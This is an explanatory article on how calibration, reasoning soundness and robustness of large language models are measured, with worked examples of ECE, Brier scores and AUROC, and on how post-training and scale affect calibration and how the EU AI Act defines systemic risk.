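# Calibration, reasoning and robustness in large language models: how they are measured, how they change with scale, and what they say about systemic risk

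## What calibration, reasoning, robustness, scale and systemic risk mean

Large language models are programs that produce text by predicting it piece by piece. Developers mostly compare them by accuracy, the share of questions in a test set (a benchmark) that a model answers correctly. Accuracy does not measure calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. It also does not measure whether the reasoning behind an answer is sound, or robustness, which is how far performance holds when wording, tools or conditions change. Some researchers and regulators treat these properties as a matter of public safety because many people and firms now depend on a small number of models.

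Two models with the same accuracy can differ in how easily their errors can be found. For example, hypothetical models A and B each answer 1,000 questions from hospital staff and get 900 right (90% accuracy). Model A's 100 errors fall at random across the questions, and it reports complete certainty in every answer. Model B's errors are all among 150 questions about drug doses for children, where it gets only 50 right and its reported confidence drops to about one in three. A hospital with time to check 150 answers can send model B's low-confidence answers to a pharmacist, and the other 850 contain no errors. Model A reports the same confidence in every answer, so the hospital can only pick 150 at random, which catches about 15 errors and leaves about 85 in use.

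Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) make the same point about AI agents, which are models set up to take actions with software tools, in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They argue that accuracy alone cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails just as often but at random. Their preference for predictable failure comes from aviation and nuclear engineering, where engineers model how a system can fail and plan for those failures.

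### How a language model produces an answer

A model works with tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. At each step it computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, given the text so far. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. If z_i is the score of token i and T is a setting called temperature, the probability of token i is

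p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) works through a toy case in which a customer-service agent has four possible next tokens, with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At a temperature of 1, the exponentials of these scores are 12.18, 3.86, 2.72 and 0.37, which sum to about 19.13. The leading token therefore has a probability of 12.18 / 19.13, or 0.637. A lower temperature concentrates probability on the leading token, and a higher one spreads it more evenly across all four.

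| Next token | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| Escalate the case | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| Ask for clarification | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| Deny the request | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

The software then picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities, so at a temperature of 1 about 36 runs in 100 begin with something other than looking up the order. In an agent, a different token can lead to a different tool call, which returns different information, so two runs of the same request may have different outcomes.

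The 0.637 is the probability that a particular token comes next in the text, not the probability that looking up the order is the right thing to do. Much of the research on calibration tests whether token probabilities are a usable guide to correctness.

Runs can differ even when sampling is switched off. Hydari and Iqbal list other sources of variation, including databases and web pages that change between runs, new model versions, and the way a server groups requests together. Rounding can also change the output. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports 2025 tests of greedy decoding across 12 combinations of chips and settings. The accuracy of one small reasoning model on a mathematics contest varied with a standard deviation of up to 9% when the computer stored numbers in a coarse 16-bit format, and hardly at all in a 32-bit format. The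 most likely next tokens often have nearly equal probabilities, so a tiny rounding difference can decide between them, and every later token builds on that choice. The contest has only 30 problems a year, so one changed answer moves the score by more than three points, which exaggerates the variation.

A model's probabilities come from training, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes in stages. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples of text and other content over weeks or months. This process adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numerical weights, to improve its predictions. Post-training then refines this base model for use. Developers may train it further on selected examples or apply reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The reward can be based on human preferences or on a result that a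 computer can check, such as a correct sum or working code. Because pre-training favours good probabilities for text, whereas post-training favours answers that people like or that pass a check, a model's confidence can mean something different after post-training.

Post-training also produces reasoning models, which write out long working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until someone grinds it, and sits dry until it drowns. A reasoning model listed a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compared them with the clues, and correctly chose the coffee bean. A model without reasoning answered "sugar cube" and explained just as fluently how each line fitted.

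### Four meanings of scale

A claim that some property "improves with scale" may refer to any of four quantities. Model size is the number of parameters. Training compute is the total arithmetic in the training run, which depends on both model size and the amount of data. Test-time compute is the arithmetic a model uses while answering, mostly to produce longer reasoning or more attempts. It can grow a hundredfold without any change to the model. General capability over successive releases combines the effects of the other three with those of better data and methods.

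A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, that describes how a model's loss (its error in predicting text) falls as a power of model size, data or training compute. According to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), doubling the number of parameters lowers the loss by only about 5%, and halving the loss takes roughly 10,000 times as many parameters. Scaling laws are influential because they hold over many orders of magnitude, which lets developers forecast the loss of an expensive model from cheaper ones. But *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes predicting performance on particular tasks from loss as an unsolved problem, and calibration and robustness are even further removed from the loss that a scaling law predicts.

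Researchers track general capability by combining many benchmarks into one number, a capability index. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) use data from about 40 benchmarks and 200 models to give each model a capability score, much like a chess rating, and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. They acknowledge that a single number oversimplifies, but it allows comparisons between models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. They also found that the training compute needed to reach a given score falls about sixfold each year, so compute alone does not determine capability.

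Post-training makes the quantities diverge further. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), chief science officer at Claude's developer Anthropic, points out that pre-training loss can forecast a model's strength after pre-training but leaves out what reinforcement learning adds. A Japanese news summary of the post, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), gives two examples. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on a capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best index score began rising 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models began to appear.

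A trend along one of these lines therefore may not hold along another. Even if the larger models in a family are better calibrated than the smaller ones, next year's release, trained with far more reinforcement learning, may not be better calibrated too, and a given model's confidence may not become more accurate when it reasons for longer.

### Calibration, sound reasoning, consistency and robustness

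A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days that carry a 70% forecast. Similarly, a language model is well calibrated if 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. The model may write down its confidence as a number, or the confidence may be implicit in its token probabilities. Model A is overconfident because it reports 100% confidence in every answer but gets only 90% right. If it reported 90% every time, it would be perfectly calibrated, but the hospital still wouldn't know which answers to check. That depends on discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Model B is well calibrated and has good discrimination.

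Soundness of reasoning concerns how a system reaches an answer. A pupil who cancels the sixes in 16/64 correctly gets 1/4, but the same method wrongly turns 26/63 into 2/3. For this reason, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, count a correct answer after invalid reasoning as a failure. They require the working to follow from the available information, rest on checked sources, cover what the task requires, and not contradict itself on repetition when the system claims certainty. If a system detects a gap in its working and hands the question to a person, they count that as a success, although a plain accuracy score would record a missing answer. Faithfulness is a separate difficulty, because the written working may not reflect what produced the answer.

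Consistency means getting the same result when the same task is repeated under the same conditions. An agent that fails a task on every attempt is therefore perfectly consistent on it. Rabanser and colleagues also apply the idea to the steps an agent takes and the resources it uses, because an auditor may need to know how an agent reached its result and a business has to budget for the cost. Measuring consistency requires repeated runs through a benchmark, since Model A's 100 errors might fall on the same questions the next day or on 100 different ones.

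Robustness is the ability to keep working when the input or the surroundings change. An agent is not robust if it handles "cancel my subscription" but fails on "end my plan", or if it breaks down when a database returns its columns in a new order or a tool stops responding. Rabanser and colleagues test only natural variation and accidental faults, while Pan and colleagues include adversarial conditions, in which somebody is trying to make the system fail. A model could therefore do well on the narrower definition and badly on the wider one. Reliability is the umbrella term for calibration, discrimination, consistency and robustness, and it is separate from accuracy.

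### Two meanings of systemic risk

The older meaning of systemic risk comes from finance. After the 2008 crisis, the G20 governments asked the International Monetary Fund, the Bank for International Settlements and the Financial Stability Board how to recognise institutions whose failure would endanger everybody else. The resulting report, *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments* (2009), defines systemic risk as the risk of a disruption to financial services that arises from damage to all or part of the financial system and could seriously harm the real economy. A fall in share prices meets this definition if it weakens banks so much that they cut lending, but not if it only makes shareholders poorer.

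The guidance uses three criteria: an institution's size, how easily others could replace its services, and how closely it is connected to the rest of the system. It adds that small institutions can matter collectively if they fall into distress at the same time. Similarly, model B is a better choice than model A for one hospital, but if every hospital uses it and busy staff ignore its low confidence, they will all make the same errors in children's doses.

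A newer meaning of systemic risk comes from Article 3, point 65, of the EU AI Act. It applies to general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into their products. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) divides the definition into three elements, and a risk must meet all three.

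The risk must first be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. *Recital 111*, part of the AI Act's explanatory preamble, states that systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities. How much the definition covers depends on the meaning of "specific". If the word covers only kinds of risk that older models do not pose at all, very little qualifies, because older models can also assist cyberattacks and spread disinformation. If it covers any risk from an ability that the most advanced models have, even one that older models share, then fabricated facts qualify too, because ordinary text generation is such an ability. Hacker and colleagues would prefer a broad definition but conclude that the Act supports a narrower one, under which a risk counts when it is significantly greater in the most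 advanced models than in others. A high rate of confident errors would then fall outside the definition if older models made such errors just as often.

The risk must also have a significant impact on the Union market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Hacker and colleagues object that discrimination or false information can do grave damage with little visible effect on the market, and they argue that "market" should be read to include the rights that European law builds into it.

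Finally, the risk must be one that "can be propagated at scale across the value chain". A flaw in a model can pass to the companies that build products on it, and from them to their customers. This element is the closest to the financial meaning of systemic risk, although flaws in models spread downward from a supplier, whereas banks can also cause each other to fail. A larger difference is that the Act starts from the capabilities of a single model rather than from the connections between institutions, as financial regulators do.

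Specialists use the term "systemic risk" differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves it for the effects of widespread use on society and the economy, such as lost jobs and weakened human autonomy, and classifies reliability failures as "malfunctions". The AI Act connects reliability with systemic risk in Recital 110, reproduced in full in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024). According to the recital, systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities and reach, and "model reliability" is one of the factors that influence them, alongside misuse, fairness, security, autonomy and access to tools. The recital does not define reliability or specify how to measure it.

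## How calibration is measured

To measure calibration, researchers need a confidence figure for every answer, a record of which answers were right, and a formula that compares the two. They obtain confidence figures in at least five ways and use several formulas, so the same model can look well or badly calibrated depending on which method and formula they choose.

### Getting a confidence figure

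The most direct measure of a model's confidence is the probability it assigns to the tokens of its answer. For a multiple-choice question, a tester takes the probabilities of the letters A to D and rescales them to sum to one. This works only if the developer exposes the probabilities. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), Michael, BenShushan and colleagues tested 11 models but could not obtain usable probabilities from DeepSeek's models or OpenAI's o3.

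Calibration is harder to measure for free-text answers, because the probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" give the same answer but have different probabilities, and neither is the probability that the model will name Canberra in some form. Written reasoning also causes a problem, because once a model has written reasoning that concludes the answer is C, it is almost certain to give C as its answer letter, however weak the argument was. The token probability then mostly measures whether the model repeats its own conclusion. Michael and colleagues published their token-probability results despite this flaw because they had committed to the analysis in advance.

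A tester can instead ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, which requires only ordinary access. These percentages are often coarse. On one of Michael and colleagues' question sets, models without reasoning training gave a multiple of 5% in 91% of cases, and reasoning models did so in 61%. The percentages also depend on the prompt. In *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, Han, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave o3 simple mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark. It got 97% right, but its calibration error (a measure of the gap between confidence and accuracy) was 24%. When they also asked o3 to explain its confidence, the error fell to 9%, although it gave no explanation and its accuracy barely changed. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) found that telling three older models to answer as an expert, a layman, or a person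 of a particular race, gender or age changed their stated confidence but not their accuracy.

The P(True) method measures confidence as the probability a model assigns to the token "true" when asked whether a given answer is correct. It works for answers of any length and avoids round numbers, but it requires token probabilities. It is also sensitive to who appears to have given the answer. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense presented identical answers either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message. Across six models, average confidence in answers presented as the model's own was 16 percentage points higher under P(True), 18 points higher for stated percentages, and 27 points higher when models chose from seven phrases between "very low" and "very high".

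The same experiments show how much the choice of method matters. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) for the chat versions of the three larger models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. ECE is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

| Model | Token probabilities | P(True) | Stated percentage | Verbal scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.109 | 0.113 | 0.414 | 0.451 |
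| Qwen3 (30B) | 0.137 | 0.194 | 0.676 | 0.567 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 0.245 | 0.318 | 0.677 | 0.456 |

Stated percentages are probably better calibrated than this in ordinary use. For every method except token probabilities, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues presented each of the four options in turn as the model's own answer, so three-quarters of the answers tested were wrong. A model that gives high confidence to whatever appears as its own reply will look very badly calibrated on such a test. Michael and colleagues asked models to divide their confidence among all the options at once. For GPT-4o and two Llama models, the stated percentages were then about as well calibrated as the token probabilities, and often slightly better. In Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' tests, moving the answer into the user's message also reduced calibration error, but by lowering confidence, which would increase the error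 for a model that is already underconfident.

A tester can also estimate confidence by asking the same question, say, ten times with sampling switched on and counting how many answers agree with the most common one. This needs only ordinary access to the model but multiplies the computation. Han and colleagues considered resampling impractical for hard reasoning questions because it would take 100 times the computation.

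Simple counting fails if the same answer comes back in different words. Semantic entropy deals with this by grouping answers by meaning, typically with a second model that checks whether each of two answers implies the other. If p_k is the share of answers in group k, the entropy is

H = −Σ_k p_k ln p_k

If seven of ten answers name Canberra and three name Sydney, the entropy is 0.61. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed in meaning. A tester can rank answers by entropy, but has to use past results to convert it to a probability before calculating calibration. The model that groups answers by meaning can also make mistakes. The larger weakness is that no method based on agreement can detect an error that a model makes every time, since ten answers of "Sydney" would also have an entropy of 0.

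A trained probe is a small classifier that predicts from a model's internal activations whether its answer is right. A common form is logistic regression:

confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

Here h is the list of activations, and the researcher fits the weights w and the constant b to questions with known answers. A trained probe adds almost no computation, but it requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders have only for models with public weights. It can also fail on questions unlike those used to train it. If the model got most history questions right and most law questions wrong in the training set, the probe may have learned to recognise the subject rather than the errors.

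### Scoring confidence against results

Suppose that model C answers 100 questions. It reports a confidence of 0.9 in 60 answers, of which 48 (80%) are right, and 0.6 in the other 40, of which 20 (50%) are right. To calculate ECE, a tester sorts the answers into groups, or bins, of similar confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the size of each bin:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |acc_b − conf_b|

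N is the number of answers, n_b is the number in bin b, and acc_b and conf_b are that bin's accuracy and average confidence. Model C is ten points overconfident in both bins, so its ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.10.

Root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error squares the gaps before averaging and then takes the square root:

RMS error = √( Σ_b (n_b / N) × (acc_b − conf_b)² )

Model C's RMS error is also 0.10, because its two gaps are equal. If the gaps were 0.02 for the 60 answers and 0.22 for the 40, ECE would still be 0.10, but the RMS error would rise to 0.14. The RMS error is never lower than ECE on the same bins, so comparing one paper's ECE with another's RMS error puts the model with the RMS figure at a disadvantage.

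Neither formula shows whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. Michael and colleagues measure this by subtracting accuracy from average confidence. Their 11 models were 88% confident on average and right 79% of the time, so they were overconfident by nine percentage points.

The Brier score needs no bins. If c_i is the confidence in answer i, and y_i is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

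Brier = (1/N) × Σ_i (c_i − y_i)²

For model C, the 48 right answers at 0.9 confidence contribute 0.01 each and the 12 wrong ones 0.81 each. At 0.6, the 20 right answers contribute 0.16 each and the 20 wrong ones 0.36 each. The total is 20.6, and dividing it by the 100 answers gives a Brier score of 0.206.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a model gets the best expected score by reporting its true belief. If an answer has a probability q of being right and the model reports c, the expected score is

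q(1 − c)² + (1 − q)c² = (c − q)² + q(1 − q)

The expected score is lowest when the reported confidence c equals the true probability q. If q is 0.7, for example, reporting 0.7 has an expected score of 0.21, while reporting 1 has an expected score of 0.30. Without the square, the rule would reward exaggeration, because the expected score would be 0.42 for reporting 0.7 and 0.30 for reporting 1.

ECE is not a proper scoring rule, as a comparison with model D shows. Model D gets the same 68 answers right but reports 0.68 every time. Its ECE is zero, although it has no discrimination. A three-part decomposition of the Brier score separates the two properties:

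Brier = Σ_b (n_b / N)(conf_b − acc_b)² − Σ_b (n_b / N)(acc_b − acc)² + acc(1 − acc)

The decomposition is exact when all the answers in a bin have the same confidence. The term with conf_b measures miscalibration and is 0.010 for model C. The subtracted term, resolution, measures how far accuracy in the bins differs from overall accuracy (acc) and is 0.0216. The remaining term, acc(1 − acc), depends only on accuracy and is 0.2176. Model C's Brier score is therefore 0.010 − 0.0216 + 0.2176 = 0.206. Model D has neither miscalibration nor resolution, so its Brier score is 0.2176.

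AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination alone. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = (pairs where the right answer has higher confidence + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

Model C has 68 right and 32 wrong answers, which make 68 × 32 = 2,176 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in 48 × 20 = 960 pairs, and 976 pairs are ties. Each tie counts as half, so AUROC is (960 + 488) / 2,176, or about 0.67. For model D, every pair is a tie, so AUROC is 0.5.

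| Measure | Model C | Model D | Model C, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.206 | 0.218 | 0.196 |
| AUROC | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

The last column shows model C's results with every 0.9 replaced by 0.8 and every 0.6 by 0.5. This correction is easy as long as new questions resemble the old ones. It can't help model D, whose confidence gives no information about which answers are more likely to be correct.

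A Brier score also depends on accuracy, which complicates comparisons between models. In *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 200 private four-option questions and compared them with one person, who had internet access and a minute per question. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103 with 82.7% accuracy, and the person scored 0.105 with 70.5%. If each had reported their overall accuracy as their confidence on every question, they would have scored 0.143 and 0.208. Varying confidence between questions therefore improved the person's score by 0.103 and the model's by only 0.040, although their final scores are almost equal.

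A score worse than the benchmark's baseline does not necessarily mean that a model is poorly calibrated. The baseline is 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random among four options and always reporting 25% confidence. Five of the 15 models did worse. But a model that gets half its answers right and always reports 50% confidence would also do worse, scoring 0.25, even though it is perfectly calibrated and twice as accurate as random guessing.

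### Abstention

A model that is unsure can decline to answer. Ordinary accuracy discourages this, because a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, so even a wild guess can only help. A scoring rule can change the incentive by penalising errors. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t / (1 − t) points, where t is a threshold that the tester chooses. The expected score for answering with a probability q of being right is

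q − (1 − q) × t / (1 − t)

This is positive only if q is greater than t. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses three points, and a model should answer only if its confidence is above 75%. Model C would answer its 60 high-confidence questions and score 48 − 12 × 3 = 12 points. Model D's confidence never reaches the threshold, so it would abstain on every question and score 0. Either model would score −28 if it answered all 100 questions. A suitable threshold depends on the use, since a wrong drug dose does more harm than a wrong film recommendation.

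Some benchmarks now include such an incentive. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* explains how the company calculates its capability index. A test of 3,000 knowledge questions makes up 15% of the index, with 10 percentage points for accuracy and 5 for a low hallucination rate.

Researchers who ask models for probabilities must also decide how to score missing answers. ffrench-Constant and colleagues replaced each refusal with a random option at 25% confidence, because leaving refusals out would inflate the scores of models that refuse the hardest questions. Michael and colleagues left out replies they could not parse, including 54 in which a model hedged with phrases such as "maybe", and kept only questions that every model had answered. This reduced one set of logic problems from 230 to 86, and those 86 may be easier than the rest. Models also refuse for reasons other than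 doubt. When ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked models to recall a particular word from a well-known book, most refusals were about copyright.

### What distorts the figures

The choice of bins can hide miscalibration. Suppose a model gets 90% of answers right when it reports a confidence of 0.6 and 60% right when it reports 0.9, with the same number of answers at each level. Its ECE is 0.30 if each level has its own bin, but zero if both fall into one wide bin, because the errors cancel. Ten bins of equal width are common, and Michael and colleagues add an eleventh for answers with a confidence of exactly 1.

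Small samples have the opposite effect and make models look less calibrated than they are. If a bin holds ten answers that each have a 70% chance of being right, a perfectly calibrated model's observed accuracy in that bin will differ from 70% by 11 points on average. With 1,000 answers, the average difference is about one point. ECE counts a difference in either direction as error, so these chance differences do not cancel across bins. Results for each of ffrench-Constant and colleagues' four categories, which have 50 questions each, are therefore much less certain than results for the full set.

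Errors in a benchmark's answer key make models look overconfident. If a model reports 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time, but one in ten answers in the key is wrong, the benchmark will mark only about 81% of the model's answers as right, and the model will appear overconfident by nine points.

Difficulty also affects calibration. Michael and colleagues varied it with the LifeEval test, which gives a model a person's sex and current minimum age. The model estimates the age at death and the probability that this estimate is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables supply the true probability, so small samples and wrong answer keys don't affect the result. Models gave an average probability of 34% for being within one year, but the true probability was about 10%. For 20 years, they gave 81%, and the true probability was 92%.

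Psychologists have long known this pattern in people as the hard-easy effect, and Michael and colleagues favour regression to the mean as the explanation. If confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, it falls too little on hard questions and rises too little on easy ones, so a test of only hard questions will find overconfidence. *Alvorada-Bench* (2025), which uses Brazilian university entrance exams, describes recent models as well calibrated. When the models reported little uncertainty, over 90% of their answers were right, and accuracy fell steadily as reported uncertainty rose. That steady fall is evidence of good discrimination more than of calibration, but the contrast with harder tests is still large.

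### Humanity's Last Exam and its selection effect

The best-known reports of very high calibration errors come from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 expert-written questions released in January 2025 by the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and the company Scale AI. Each model gives an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%, from which the organisers calculate the RMS calibration error. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) reported errors from 73% for DeepSeek-R1 to 89% for GPT-4o, with accuracies between 2.7% and 13.4%. They concluded that models do not recognise when questions are beyond their abilities.

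But the organisers had selected the questions because models failed them. Contributors first submitted each question to several leading models, and it went on to human reviewers only if the models got it wrong or, for multiple choice, did worse on average than random guessing. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 submissions passed. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low accuracy partly results from this filter, and the same reasoning applies to calibration. If a perfectly calibrated model reports 80% confidence in 1,000 answers, 200 will be wrong. A benchmark of those 200 questions would show an accuracy of zero and a calibration error of 80%.

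The submission numbers allow a rough estimate of how much the filter could explain. For about 81% of the submissions, at least one model answered well enough to eliminate the question, so no single model could have got much more than 81% right. A calibrated model that reported 81% confidence every time would therefore have an error of about 81% on the questions that remained. If its confidence were instead spread evenly between 0% and 100%, the RMS error on its failures would be about 41%. The errors at publication are compatible with fairly good calibration across all the submissions, but only for models whose confidence was hardly lower on the questions they failed than on those they got right.

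Some of the overconfidence was probably real. A calibrated model's average confidence on its failures cannot exceed its accuracy on the whole pool, so the filter could produce an average confidence of at most 81%. Han and colleagues report average confidence of 93% for OpenAI's o1 and 96% for its o3-mini.

The filter may also raise the share of questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers such a question correctly is marked wrong. If 2% of 70,000 submissions had wrong keys and all of them passed the filter, they would make up 11% of the 13,000 questions left. Expert reviewers then had to find them. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse suggested that around 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong, and the benchmark's team partly replicated the finding.

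Later models have lower calibration errors, partly because the filter did not target their mistakes. They may also simply report less confidence. Han and colleagues tested this by replacing each model's confidence with a random number between 0 and 100. This reduced o1's calibration error from 83% to 45% and o3-mini's from 80% to 42%. o3's was 34% with its own confidence figures and 36% with random ones, which is not a significant difference. Its confidence ranged widely, but Han and colleagues saw no clear relationship between confidence and accuracy, so the improvement from 83% for o1 to 34% for o3 did not give users a way to find o3's mistakes.

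On Scale Labs' current leaderboard for *Humanity's Last Exam*, calibration errors range from 20% to 89%. The most accurate model gets 54.8% right and has an error of 39%. The second most accurate model gets 46.5% right and has the lowest error, 20%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview has almost the same accuracy and an error of 51%. The gap between these last two errors could come entirely from the models' average confidence, since a model that got 46.5% right and always reported 46.5% confidence would have an error of zero. The leaderboard does not list AUROC, which would show whether the two models also differ in how well their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

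The Center for AI Safety also uses calibration error on HLE to rank models by safety. According to its *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, calibration error was one of six tests in the center's Risk Index in late 2025, alongside measures of deception and resistance to misuse. Because the six scores are averaged, a model can improve its safety ranking by reporting lower confidence on hard questions, even if its confidence scores don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones any better.

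In September 2026 the Center for AI Safety released a new version of HLE-Rolling, a continually corrected edition of HLE. Harder questions have replaced some easy ones, so calibration errors measured on it are not directly comparable with those measured on the original. HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions, came out the same month, and Claude Fable 5.2 answers about 80% of them correctly. Artificial Analysis includes HLE-Diamond in its index but scores only models' answers, not their confidence.

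## How calibration changes with model size, training and longer reasoning

Experiments mostly show that post-training worsens calibration, but the effect of model size is much less consistent than evidence from 2022 and 2023 suggested. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic found in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) that larger pre-trained models gave better-calibrated probabilities to the options of multiple-choice questions. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed that the pre-trained GPT-4 had an ECE of 0.007 on part of MMLU, which rose to 0.074 after post-training with reinforcement learning. A common reading of these results was that scale improves calibration and post-training damages it.

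### Why pre-training can produce calibrated answers

Pre-training rewards good probabilities for the next token, so we might expect those probabilities to be calibrated. It never scores the meaning of whole answers, so calibration at that level would be more surprising. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested for it in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* by asking each question 50 times, grouping the answers by meaning and taking the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. If 35 of 50 answers mean "Paris", confidence is 70%. In a semantically calibrated model, the most common answer is right for 70% of the questions with that confidence.

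Their explanation starts from the loss. Suppose that on some set of questions a base model puts 70% of its probability on its most common meaning, which is right only 60% of the time. Counting only whether the correct answer falls in that group, the average loss is

−(0.6 ln 0.7 + 0.4 ln 0.3) = 0.696

Lowering the 70% to 60% would reduce the loss to 0.673. Training that minimises loss should therefore remove the overconfidence, if the model can learn the adjustment. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce its loss. They assume, but do not prove, that pre-training finds every such adjustment, reasoning that training is unlikely to miss simple improvements.

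The adjustment is simple only if the model can predict its own answers. To make the answer "Paris" less likely overall, it has to change the probability of the first token, whether that token is "Paris", "It's" or "The", so its internal state must already contain information about the distribution of its answers. This leads to three predictions. Base models should be calibrated when they answer directly. Reinforcement learning and similar methods can break calibration, because they no longer minimise the same loss. Written reasoning can also break it, because a model often cannot predict the result of a calculation it has not yet done.

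More than 650 evaluations supported the predictions. The evaluations used four sets of mathematics and factual questions and models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including those with under a billion parameters, and more accurate base models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. A small model gets more questions wrong, but its answers also vary more between attempts, so its confidence is lower too.

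This is consistent with the 2022 result, because Kadavath and colleagues measured the probabilities of option letters, not meanings. The results may differ because very small models are bad at connecting a letter with the text of its option, so their letter probabilities partly measure a skill that improves with size.

### What post-training changes

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared six base models with their chat versions on MMLU, using token probabilities to measure confidence. On average, post-training raised ECE by 13 percentage points, and the chat format added almost three more.

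| Model | ECE, base version | ECE, chat version | Error rate, chat version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.066 | 0.167 | 0.309 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.057 | 0.109 | 0.207 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 0.043 | 0.242 | 0.270 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 0.040 | 0.137 | 0.168 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 0.062 | 0.421 | 0.419 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 0.103 | 0.245 | 0.255 |

Size makes little difference to the calibration of the base versions, and the larger Gemma model is worse calibrated than the smaller one. Among the chat versions, the larger model has a much lower ECE in every family, mostly because it makes fewer errors. A model that is certain of every answer has an ECE equal to its error rate, and both Gemma chat models are very close to that limit. The larger one makes fewer errors but is about as certain of them. For Llama, ECE is roughly half the error rate at both sizes. Only Qwen improves by more than its accuracy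 explains, with the ratio of ECE to error rate falling from 89% to 82%.

Training a model to give correct answers can make it overconfident. Suppose that, for some type of question, answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40% of the time. A model that minimises its loss in predicting text should answer A in 60% of its attempts. A model that maximises the number of right answers should always answer A, because A is more likely to be right. If we measure confidence by how often a model's attempts agree, this second model is 100% confident but only 60% accurate.

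Calibration also depends on the type of post-training. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one Mistral model. The base version and a version fine-tuned to predict example answers were better calibrated than a version that was also trained with direct preference optimisation, which teaches a model to favour preferred responses over rejected ones. According to *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), Xie and colleagues (2026) described the same pattern more generally: training a model to predict example text tends to make it calibrated, while training it to optimise a reward tends to make it overconfident.

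An overconfident model's confidence figures may still separate right answers from wrong ones. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, trained the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same mathematics problems in three ways. One version was trained to imitate a stronger model's correct solutions, one used reinforcement learning, and one used on-policy distillation, in which the stronger model corrects the Qwen model's own attempts token by token. They measured confidence by how concentrated the next-token probabilities were.

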